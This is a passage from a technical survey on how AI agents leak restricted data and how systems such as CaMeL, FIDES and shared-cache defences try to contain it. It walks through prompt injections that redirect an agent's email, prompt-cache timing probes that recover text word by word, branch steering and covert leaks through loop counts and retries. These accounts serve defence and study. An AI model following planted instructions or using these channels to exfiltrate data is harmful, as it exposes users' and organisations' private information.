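- Ranking by probability may not be the best way to guess. Carlini and colleagues say that better strategies may exist.

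Asking the model for the secret provides even weaker evidence. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) attaches secret codes to fine-tuning examples and compares the probability of the true code with that of alternatives, which can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never produces the code. A company that buys a finished model can't use this method because it can't plant the codes before training starts or access the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

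### Notes that outlive a session

An agent can also carry restricted data forward without any training, in the notes it saves between sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes how this could go wrong in a research group that shares one agent:

1. One scientist runs crystallography experiments with the agent's help.
2. The agent saves the methods and settings that worked in a shared "playbook", which also hints at the scientist's unpublished research.
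3. A colleague asks what the group has been doing.
4. The agent summarises the playbook and gives the research away.

The colleague never opens the scientist's files, so the permissions on those files don't apply. The agent saved the notes because they would help with later tasks, and its design did not distinguish useful information from information that was safe to share. Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless would have prevented this, but it would also have removed the memory feature people wanted.

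This example is hypothetical, but experiments have begun to measure how much an agent's memory can reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) used census data to set up conversations with a support agent, and compared an agent that consulted its memory with one that did not. Memory improved the answers, but it also allowed more to be inferred about the user, and the difference grew with each session. The agent would bring up something from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted, and the user would confirm it or leave it uncorrected. For instance, an agent might say "since you're caring for your mother", which would make an earlier guess look like an established fact.

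Removing identifying details from the user's messages or from the memory did not solve the problem, but a short instruction not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory, with little loss of quality. This is useful for an ordinary support agent. However, the instruction affects what the agent says and leaves the record in place, so it offers less protection against someone who can override it with a prompt injection. The experiment also examined what the record reveals about its own user, not whether a second user could access it.

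*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that privacy research in this area has done more to demonstrate leaks than to enforce limits. One attack it describes uses about thirty ordinary questions to work out whether a particular document is in an agent's data store. Even if the agent never quotes the document, revealing that it exists can be damaging, as with a file on a colleague's disciplinary hearing. According to the survey, no benchmark yet tests an agent under a single privacy policy across all the places where it handles data.

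### Comparing the remedies

Leaving restricted data out of training is the safest choice, because a model can't reveal data from its weights if that data never affected them. The agent can instead retrieve the documents when it answers, after a permission check, so a change in someone's access takes effect at once. The main difficulty is finding every copy of the data, including quotations in emails and summaries that earlier agents wrote. The model also doesn't learn the data's general patterns, such as how a hospital's specialists usually word a diagnosis.

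Separate adapters suit cases where that loss matters and the domains are few and stable. An administrator can revoke a user's access by changing which adapters the system switches on. The company can delete a domain by deleting its adapter, but with Union it must delete every combined adapter that used the domain's data. With ten domains and every combination in use, that is 512 of the 1,023 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues say their approach does not support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains, which many large organisations use to arrange their permissions.

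A developer can also use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training to limit how much any single record affects the weights. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this was the only method that eliminated the memorisation they measured, though it made the models somewhat less accurate. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it for access control because its guarantee is probabilistic. The usual guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it is poorly suited to protecting a secret that occurs in many records.

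When restricted data is already in a model's weights, unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on that data. Retraining from the start without the data achieves this but is very expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. The information may survive this, and a different prompt or further training can bring it back.

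The canary test can show that unlearning failed, but it can't prove that unlearning succeeded. If a method pushes a canary from first to last among the 2²⁰ candidates, its exposure falls from 20 bits to 0, but an attacker who suspects unlearning can read the list from the bottom and find the canary on the first guess. In a convincing result, the canaries' ranks would be as random as those of strings that nobody planted, and even that would cover only those canaries and that way of querying the model.

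An agent's notes are easier to control than weights because they are stored as ordinary records that a server can protect and delete. Giving each user a separate memory would have kept the crystallographer's playbook from the colleague, but the group would have lost the shared know-how. Separate memories also don't help when a user loses access to data. If an employee moves from HR to sales, the agent can still use its notes on salaries unless the system tracks which documents each note came from and rechecks the employee's access to them before using the note. If a company later trains a model on the notes, their contents end up in the weights, and deleting the original notes no longer removes them.

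## What response times reveal: shared prompt caches

A company that runs a model for customers may also hold short-lived copies of what the customers' agents have read. Before a model writes the first word of an answer, it computes intermediate results for every token of the prompt. Many providers store these results in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, they reuse the stored results and compute only the rest. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that on one common set-up, the first word arrived in about 22% of the usual time when the prompt was cached. Agents benefit especially, because they resend the whole list of messages at every step.

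If customers share a prompt cache, one of them can infer from a fast response that another recently sent the same text. Through this side channel, a customer can learn something without opening a file or making a request that a server would refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise this kind of shared mechanism.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). In one set of trials, they sent a prompt from one account and then a prompt with the same beginning from another, so a cache hit was possible. In the other set, the prompt was new, so a hit was impossible. If answers came faster in the first set, the two accounts shared a cache.

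Here is a small example with invented timings, in milliseconds:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit possible | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 410 |
| Hit impossible | 390 | 400 | 405 | 420 | 430 |

The 410-millisecond response might have come from a server without the cached text. To compare the two rows, Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the first row's largest lead in the share of answers that have arrived. By 180 milliseconds, 80% of the answers in the first row have arrived and none in the second, so the test statistic is 0.8. If the cache made no difference, a lead that large would occur in about 4% of such experiments.

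That would be far too weak for an accusation against a named company. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in a hundred million, with a further correction for running several tests. Five timings per row can never meet that standard, because it takes 15 per row even if the rows don't overlap at all. With 250 per row, a lead of about 27 percentage points is enough.

The researchers found prompt caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by late 2025 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation. Fahey repeated the audit at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, with one model at each, and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly.

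A provider that passes such a test may still share its cache, because a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms also misses weak signals. In one of Fahey's tests, the timings fell well short of the threshold, but the provider's replies also included a count of tokens read from the cache. Every reply with a count showed that one customer was getting results computed for another.

### Relays that merge their customers

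That isolation failure occurred at a relay. Many developers reach models through a relay such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter checks each customer's key, then normally contacts the provider with its own key. The provider therefore treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

Fahey found cache sharing through OpenRouter at all three providers that had kept direct customers apart, though it affected only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. Fahey contacted OpenRouter in November 2025. The company asked to see the code but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

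In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) traced where relays lose the customer's identity. They used the reported counts of cached tokens instead of timings, and tested each route with four requests from their own two accounts, called Alice and Bob. The table gives the counts for OpenAI's models through one relay program, first with one provider key for both accounts and then with keys from separate organisations.

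| Request | Cached tokens, shared key | Cached tokens, separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a long random text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends a different text | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the leak. The third confirms that the cache was working, which matters because a zero for Bob would mean little if it weren't. The fourth shows that the count is not always positive.

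Sun and colleagues ran five relay programs, none of which gives each customer a separate provider key by default. In August 2026 they also examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter and found that accounts shared prompt caches for 12 of them. One model tested negative, and the other 15 gave unclear results or were not tested. Providers are part of the cause. The researchers report that Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, so a relay that serves 101 customers through one organisation has to put at least two of them in the same workspace.

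### From a yes or no to the text itself

A single cache hit confirms a guess, so someone who has obtained what looks like a rival's secret prompt could check whether anybody is using it, but not who is. To learn text they don't have, an attacker must start from a beginning they know, try possible next words, keep the one that produces a hit, and repeat.

The known beginning of the prompt has to be long, because providers often cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. Agents make this condition easy to meet, since all 17 published sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode exceed that minimum. The user's private request comes after these instructions.

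Guessing one word at a time takes far fewer guesses than guessing a whole sequence. In a controlled test through a commercial relay, Sun and colleagues recovered a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four possibilities. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 such sequences, but an attacker going word by word needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run without a victim.

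Conditions were favourable, however, because the four options were known and the relay counted cached tokens individually. Many routes count them only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-word matches. The same procedure would need about 98,000 requests if there were 2,048 possible words per position, and the victim's entry would have to stay in the cache throughout. The researchers found no commercial service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. Gu and colleagues did not manage to extract prompts either.

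Attackers who have only response times must also deal with noise. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this noise on a live server. With no added load, the cached prompt was faster than the uncached one in 69.5% of comparisons. When extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, this fell to 52.5%, little better than chance. Taking the majority of nine comparisons would raise the figures to 89.5% and 56.2%. By the same calculation, being right 95% of the time would take about 15 comparisons in the first case and more than 1,000 in the second. Repeating a guess is also awkward because the attacker's own earlier request may now be in the cache.

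Abu Bakar does not recommend relying on a busy server as a defence, and the timing signal partly recovered at full load. The signal is also stronger for larger models, which take longer to process an uncached prompt. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tried a published attack that looks for one hidden token among 467 candidates. It succeeded 92.4% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model and 6.2% of the time against a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

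The most exposed secrets are those with few possible values. Suppose a clinic's agent sends a standard form that an outsider knows word for word, except for a test result that is either "positive" or "negative". If all the values are equally likely and each guess gets a clear answer, then

> P(attacker learns the secret) = (number of guesses + 1) ÷ number of possible values

The extra one is there because the attacker can always pick one of the values not yet ruled out. For the clinic's form, a single guess gives (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 100%. For a random four-digit PIN stored as one token, it gives 0.02%. The outsider must also have the rest of the form exactly right, since a different word near the start prevents any match after it. (Some services use semantic caches, which reuse work for questions with a similar meaning, so there a near match may be enough.)

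### Separate caches, delays and their costs

A provider can stop customers from reusing each other's results, or allow it and hide the difference in speed. The first three rows below are from Yan and Zhang's measurements, and the last is from a cost model by Sun and colleagues.

| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | First word 44–46% later on the 14-billion-parameter model |
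| Delay every answer to a sensitive prompt | First word after 417 ms instead of about 150 |
| Delay only while someone is probing | About 150 ms normally, 418 during an attack |
| Share only the public start of a prompt | Token costs up 1.7–2.5% |

Separate caches are the simplest remedy and the easiest to check, but the provider has to process the same text again for every customer. Under heavy load, Yan and Zhang's server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with a shared cache as with separate caches. In the cost model, complete separation more than doubled relay customers' token costs, because they lost the discount on the long instructions that many agents share.

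Separating caches by organisation also doesn't protect groups within a company from each other. If HR's agent and a salesperson use the same company account, the salesperson may be able to test guesses about HR's prompts. The company needs separate workspaces or accounts for groups that aren't allowed to read each other's data.

The provider or relay can limit sharing to the public start of a prompt by adding a secret value for each customer where the private text begins. Nothing after that point can then match another customer's prompt. Addagada estimates from a simulation that this preserves 93% of the benefit of caching. Someone still has to decide which text is public, and a client's name left in a "public" template would be exposed.

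Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, avoids part of this sorting by looking for the attack. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users seldom do. Mirage allows one new continuation of a sensitive prompt at full speed, then delays further answers until they take as long as uncached ones. The model keeps working at full speed for everyone else. This cut the success rate of three published attacks to 0.4% or less. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a system that also reacts to behaviour, flagging suspicious reuse between customers and isolating only the affected text.

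Allowing an attacker one guess is harmless if the secret is a password, but one guess is enough for the clinic's form. For secrets like that, the provider has to separate the private text or delay every answer. Delays don't help if each reply still includes the number of tokens that came from the cache, as in the relay tests. To hide cache hits between customers, a provider would also have to hide them in its token counts and prices.

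### Topics inferred from encrypted replies

An eavesdropper can learn from timing without being a customer of the chat service. These services usually stream an answer, sending each word or word fragment as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length, so anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or a café's Wi-Fi operator, sees the size and timing of every piece.

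In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version to 28 models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the encrypted replies, holding out 20 versions for testing. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that were flagged).

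They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same number of models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. That is more than the data can support. Suppose one unrelated conversation in 10,000 sets off an alarm. For each target conversation, the eavesdropper would then expect 0.2 correct alarms and one false one:

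> precision = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

The main experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to rule out an error rate like that. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about the projection. A list that correctly identifies one suspect in six could still be useful to a government looking for dissidents.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

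OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a reply. In a test on one of Microsoft's models, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because it doesn't change the timing. McDonald and Bar Or still think it probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most of the models they tried, but it made the display less smooth. Inserting fake pieces keeps the display smooth but doubles or triples the traffic.

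Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic alone with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It could still identify the task to some extent from the traffic of just one agent in a team. The researchers ran the models on their own server and gave the classifier only those ten options, so accuracy would probably be lower on a busy office network.

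Some leaks reveal the text itself as well as its topic. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a paper on speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. Correct guesses produce larger bursts of output, so the traffic depends on how predictable the text is. When the system drew its guesses from a store of confidential documents, an attacker could extract their contents at more than 25 tokens a second.

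Organisations that run agents can often turn streaming off, because an agent can usually wait for the whole reply. With streaming off, an eavesdropper sees only the reply's total length and how long it took. This probably protects a single chat better than a long task, because the eavesdropper can still see how many calls an agent makes and how long it pauses between them to use its tools.

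## Tracking data outside the model: CaMeL and information-flow control

An organisation can also track the data instead of closing routes one at a time. Information-flow control labels data and sets rules for where the labelled data, and anything derived from it, may go. Ordinary software around the language model keeps the labels and enforces the rules, so the protection doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside the model.

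CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind project, is a leading system of this kind for agents. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025. Microsoft's FIDES appeared the same year, and much of the 2026 work builds on one or the other.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models, a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL puts them together:

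1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a document, such as a client's name, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter stores each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it).
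5. Before every tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A prompt injection in a document can change a value, but it can't add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It isn't enough by itself, because an attacker may only need to change a value that a legitimate step will use. The labels and policies address this kind of attack.

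### Sending the meeting notes to Bob

Suppose Ana tells her agent: "Send the meeting notes to Bob. His address is in the notes." Her colleague Chen has pasted an outsider's email into the notes, and it gives Bob's address as bob@rival.example. The privileged model writes a program like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
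```

The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the false address. By the third line, the interpreter holds these values:

| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Text of the notes | Shared notes file | Ana, Bob and Chen, at their firm.example addresses |
| address | bob@rival.example | Shared notes file, quarantined model | The same three people |

Suppose the firm's policy for email is that every recipient must be a permitted reader of the message:

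> recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the body

The only recipient, bob@rival.example, is not among the three permitted addresses, so the interpreter blocks the call. The notes stay inside the firm even though the quarantined model gave the wrong answer and no part of the system detected that the pasted email was an attack.

A value inherits the labels of everything that went into it. If the program had merged the notes with a budget that only Ana and Dev may read, the result could go only to people with access to both:

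> {Ana, Bob, Chen} ∩ {Ana, Dev} = {Ana}

Translating or summarising the notes doesn't remove their labels either, which is a large improvement on a filter that searches outgoing messages for particular words.

The readers rule would still let an attacker redirect the notes to Chen, who may read them but isn't the person Ana named. A second rule could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as Ana's request or the company directory. This would stop the redirection, but it would also block Bob's genuine address if the program took it from the notes, because genuine and planted addresses from the same file have identical labels. Information-flow control therefore blocks some legitimate tasks along with the attacks.

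### FIDES and deliberate release

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward three emails, the model can pass the variable to the mail tool without reading them.

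Some tasks depend on the content of the data. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event for any meeting request in those emails, the planning model has to find out whether they contain one. It can open the variable, but the whole conversation is then labeled "untrusted", and FIDES blocks any later consequential actions. Or it can have a quarantined model answer a question in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

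FIDES records the data's format in the label, so a policy can let the planning model act on a single yes or no, which is too short to carry a prompt injection, but not on free text. Treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement, and deliberately releasing restricted data to more people is called declassification.

However, twenty yes-or-no answers can together distinguish 2²⁰ values, about a million, which is enough to identify an exact salary. A policy that releases such answers therefore also needs to limit their number. Costa and colleagues did not use the fixed formats in their main tests, so those tests don't measure how much the formats help or what information they let through.

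### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks set in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. It plants prompt injections in the data the agent reads. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. Later tests separate the performance lost by splitting the agent in two from that lost by enforcing policies.

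In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They also report results for TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through the programming language Haskell. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The first two rows are averages across the four settings and were obtained with GPT-4o, a much older model than the GPT-5.2 used for the CaMeL and Randori rows.

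| System | AgentDojo tasks | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | All four settings | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | All four settings | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| Randori | Banking | Always on | 75.0% |

With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. CaMeL resisted all 588 attacks in the reruns that finished. Its policies cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, and with them off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded. That number was low partly because, in about two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that an honest program for the task would never contain. Splitting the agent stops those attacks even without policies. An attacker who knew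 that the policies were off could concentrate on values instead, like the address in Ana's notes.

Randori's higher score comes partly from endorsement, which lets its planning model specify in the program, before reading any outside data, that it will use a particular untrusted value. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. Endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had rewritten the file. CaMeL is not meant to prevent this kind of attack. A label doesn't show whether the file's instructions are honest, and the user has told the agent to follow them either way.

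Planning in advance reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL, without policies, lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The remaining failures mostly came from tasks where the need for another step only became clear after a tool returned its result.

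In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. That weakens the case for accepting this drawback, but they caution that it doesn't show the model is immune. The attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

CaMeL's drawbacks are greater for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, because the planning model had to prepare for pop-ups and error screens it could not see.

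### Checking actions without tracking data

Some systems from 2026 check each action before it runs but are much simpler. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the request with the passport, which takes a median of 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke calls this pre-action authorisation.

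In a test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Even if the attempts were independent, no successes in 879 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Uchibeke's company develops the passport.

A passport that allowed email only to firm.example would have stopped the message to Bob's false address. But it would still have let the agent send Bob the salary list, because a passport checks the request without tracking where the text came from. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes the same objection to network filters, which can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved server but not from sending an approved one data it shouldn't receive. It proposes turning rules about who may learn what into checks at a point in the network that the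 agent's traffic cannot bypass.

Wang and Zheng's process sandbox, Sandlock, can enforce a simple version of the split between reading and acting. A developer divides a task into stages with different permissions. One stage can read private files but has no network access, while another has network access but receives only what the first passes to it. The operating system enforces this without labelling each value, so anything the first stage passes on must still be safe to send.

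*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes in Scala, and the compiler rejects code that could send restricted data to the network. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

CaMeL assumes the user's request is honest, but people paste text from strangers into chatbots, as in Check Point's demonstration against ChatGPT. Stanley, Verma and Tsai (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, therefore trust neither the model nor the prompt. Their system, GAAP, asks users how it may share their private data, then tracks that data and enforces their choices. They report that it blocked every disclosure attack they tried, with a small effect on task completion.

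### What the researchers have proved

The argument for CaMeL's fixed steps is that the planning model doesn't read untrusted data, so that data can't influence which steps it writes. But nobody has proved that the interpreter tracks labels correctly, and the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work.

Costa and colleagues prove that an agent following FIDES's rules satisfies explicit secrecy, meaning that restricted data doesn't pass directly, even in altered form, into anything an unauthorised observer can read. The proof treats the model as deterministic and doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. Noninterference would cover the choice of actions, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use a publicly visible tool afterwards.

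Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, a small language they designed for agents. This includes programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorem still allows information to leak through whether a program finishes.

To rely on any of these systems, an organisation has to make three assumptions that the proofs don't establish for a particular deployment:

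- Every effect on the outside world passes through the interpreter.
- The labels are right.
- The policies refuse everything that the organisation would want refused.

### Effects outside the interpreter

By default, FIDES checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, data could leave when the employee's program displayed an image in Copilot's reply. Costa and colleagues note that developers can apply policies to replies too. Developers would need to do this if their chat window loads outside images.

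Tools can also have effects that aren't in their descriptions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a web search that changes a site's visitor statistics. OpenAI's agents left queries in this sort of record at Vanderbilt. A shell tool is even harder to track because the interpreter can't follow the programs that a command starts, so developers still need to run the shell in a sandbox.

The hardware that runs the model is also outside the interpreter. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes an attack in which a program shares a graphics processor with an agent and infers the agent's approval rules from the program's own timing. The attack can work without the agent making a tool call.

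### Labels that are wrong or get lost

Most companies' files lack the labels these systems need. Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients. This rule is sensible but would be too strict if the recipients had shared the email with others. A system that takes the permitted readers from a company's file permissions will copy any mistakes in them. If someone has accidentally shared the salary list with all staff, the policy will let the agent send it to all staff.

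Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The second agent fetched the data from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The first agent then put the resulting summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

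The researchers had switched policies off for this test, but a readers rule might not have helped, because the third agent received the summary as part of its request, without the original labels. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps the labels when data moves between agents. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the reduction from CaMeL itself.

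Bugs in the interpreter can cause the same problem. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted after the program inserted it into text.

### Policies with gaps

A fixed program may still contain a harmful path. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore pick almost any action without changing the program. Policies were off in the runs where this attack succeeded.

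Foerster and colleagues call a milder form of this "branch steering". Their agent's program includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can design an advertisement to look like one and get the agent to click through to a malicious site. It is hard to write a policy for clicks because a click can log in, delete data or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers added checks that compare the screenshot with the page's code or consult a second model, but they also developed attacks against both.

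Policies that check one call at a time can also fail to enforce a requirement about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that a security team must approve any decision to disconnect a computer. CaMeLoT turns the agent's program into a simplified map of every order in which its steps could run, then searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model can repair the program before any tool runs. The map includes some paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT may reject safe programs.

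### Loop counts, errors and timing

An agent can follow every rule about what it sends and still reveal data through the pattern of its actions. *PolicySniff* summarises the leaks that CaMeL's authors described, through requests that depend on private data, errors and timing. Tallam and Miller give a short example of the first:

```
for i in range(secret):
    fetch("ping")
```

Although no request contains the secret, whoever receives the requests can learn something about it by counting them. Similarly, if a program crashes only when a document mentions a merger, the absence of later requests reveals that the document mentions one. A program that can read a clock can also measure how long a private step took and act on the measurement.

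CaMeL's interpreter has no clock, and its strict mode deals with the other two cases. In strict mode, anything the program does inside a loop or branch that depends on private data inherits that data's labels. The interpreter would then treat each request in the example as carrying the secret, and the policy could refuse it. The policy would also refuse harmless actions more often. For example, if an agent looked up train times only when the user's calendar contained a trip, the policy could refuse the lookup because it would reveal the trip. Even though the program has no clock, an outsider could still time the requests as they arrive.

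Garby and colleagues found a leak that remains when labels spread only along the branches that actually run. In this version of their example, the account balance is private and the other two variables start out public:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 100000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

If the balance is above 100,000, the third line sets `tmp` to False and gives it a private label. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public label. The email goes out in this case, but not if the balance is lower. An attacker who can't influence the planning model would have to wait for it to write such a program by chance, so the risk is probably small in practice. But it shows why testing an interpreter on ordinary programs is weaker evidence than a proof that covers all programs.

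A more serious weakness of CaMeL's retry system is that it can leak secrets. If a program fails, CaMeL tries again from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues' implementation doesn't retry at all. Randori practises on made-up data until its program works, then runs the program once on the real data, but it can't recover from an error that didn't occur during practice.

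Developers can also limit the size of a leak instead of preventing it. If the loop above can run at most three times, the count has four possible values, from zero to three, and reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies this idea to everything an agent sends. Its monitor checks outgoing data for known sensitive values, but a model can reword or encode them, so the monitor also caps the total amount that can leave. Like limits on name lookups, this cap protects a database much better than it protects a password, which may be short enough to fit under the cap.

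### Users who approve too readily

When a policy blocks a useful task, CaMeL can ask the user for approval, but almost all of these requests will be harmless. If one in a thousand comes from an attack, a user who always clicks yes is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to start reading the requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request lacked the information users needed to decide (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a set-up script also approves whatever code the script contains.

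*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. That can be reasonable for code changes, which a user can undo, but an interruption can't recover data that has already left. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust. The paper suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

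Labels can make these requests more informative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. CaMeL's interpreter has the information to show Ana that bob@rival.example came from the notes file and is not on the list of people who may read the notes. If it did, she would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

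Asking Ana to approve the whole program at the start would interrupt her only once, but she would probably approve it. All three lines match her request, and the false address appears only after the program starts running.

Tallam and Miller suggest that how an agent asks the user for approval should depend on the risk. The agent would read open data without asking, get a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or externally visible. This should considerably reduce the number of requests, but someone has to sort the actions correctly. Loading a web page looks like reading, yet OpenAI's agents used page loads to write to a German wiki.

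## Testing a boundary whose routes are not all known

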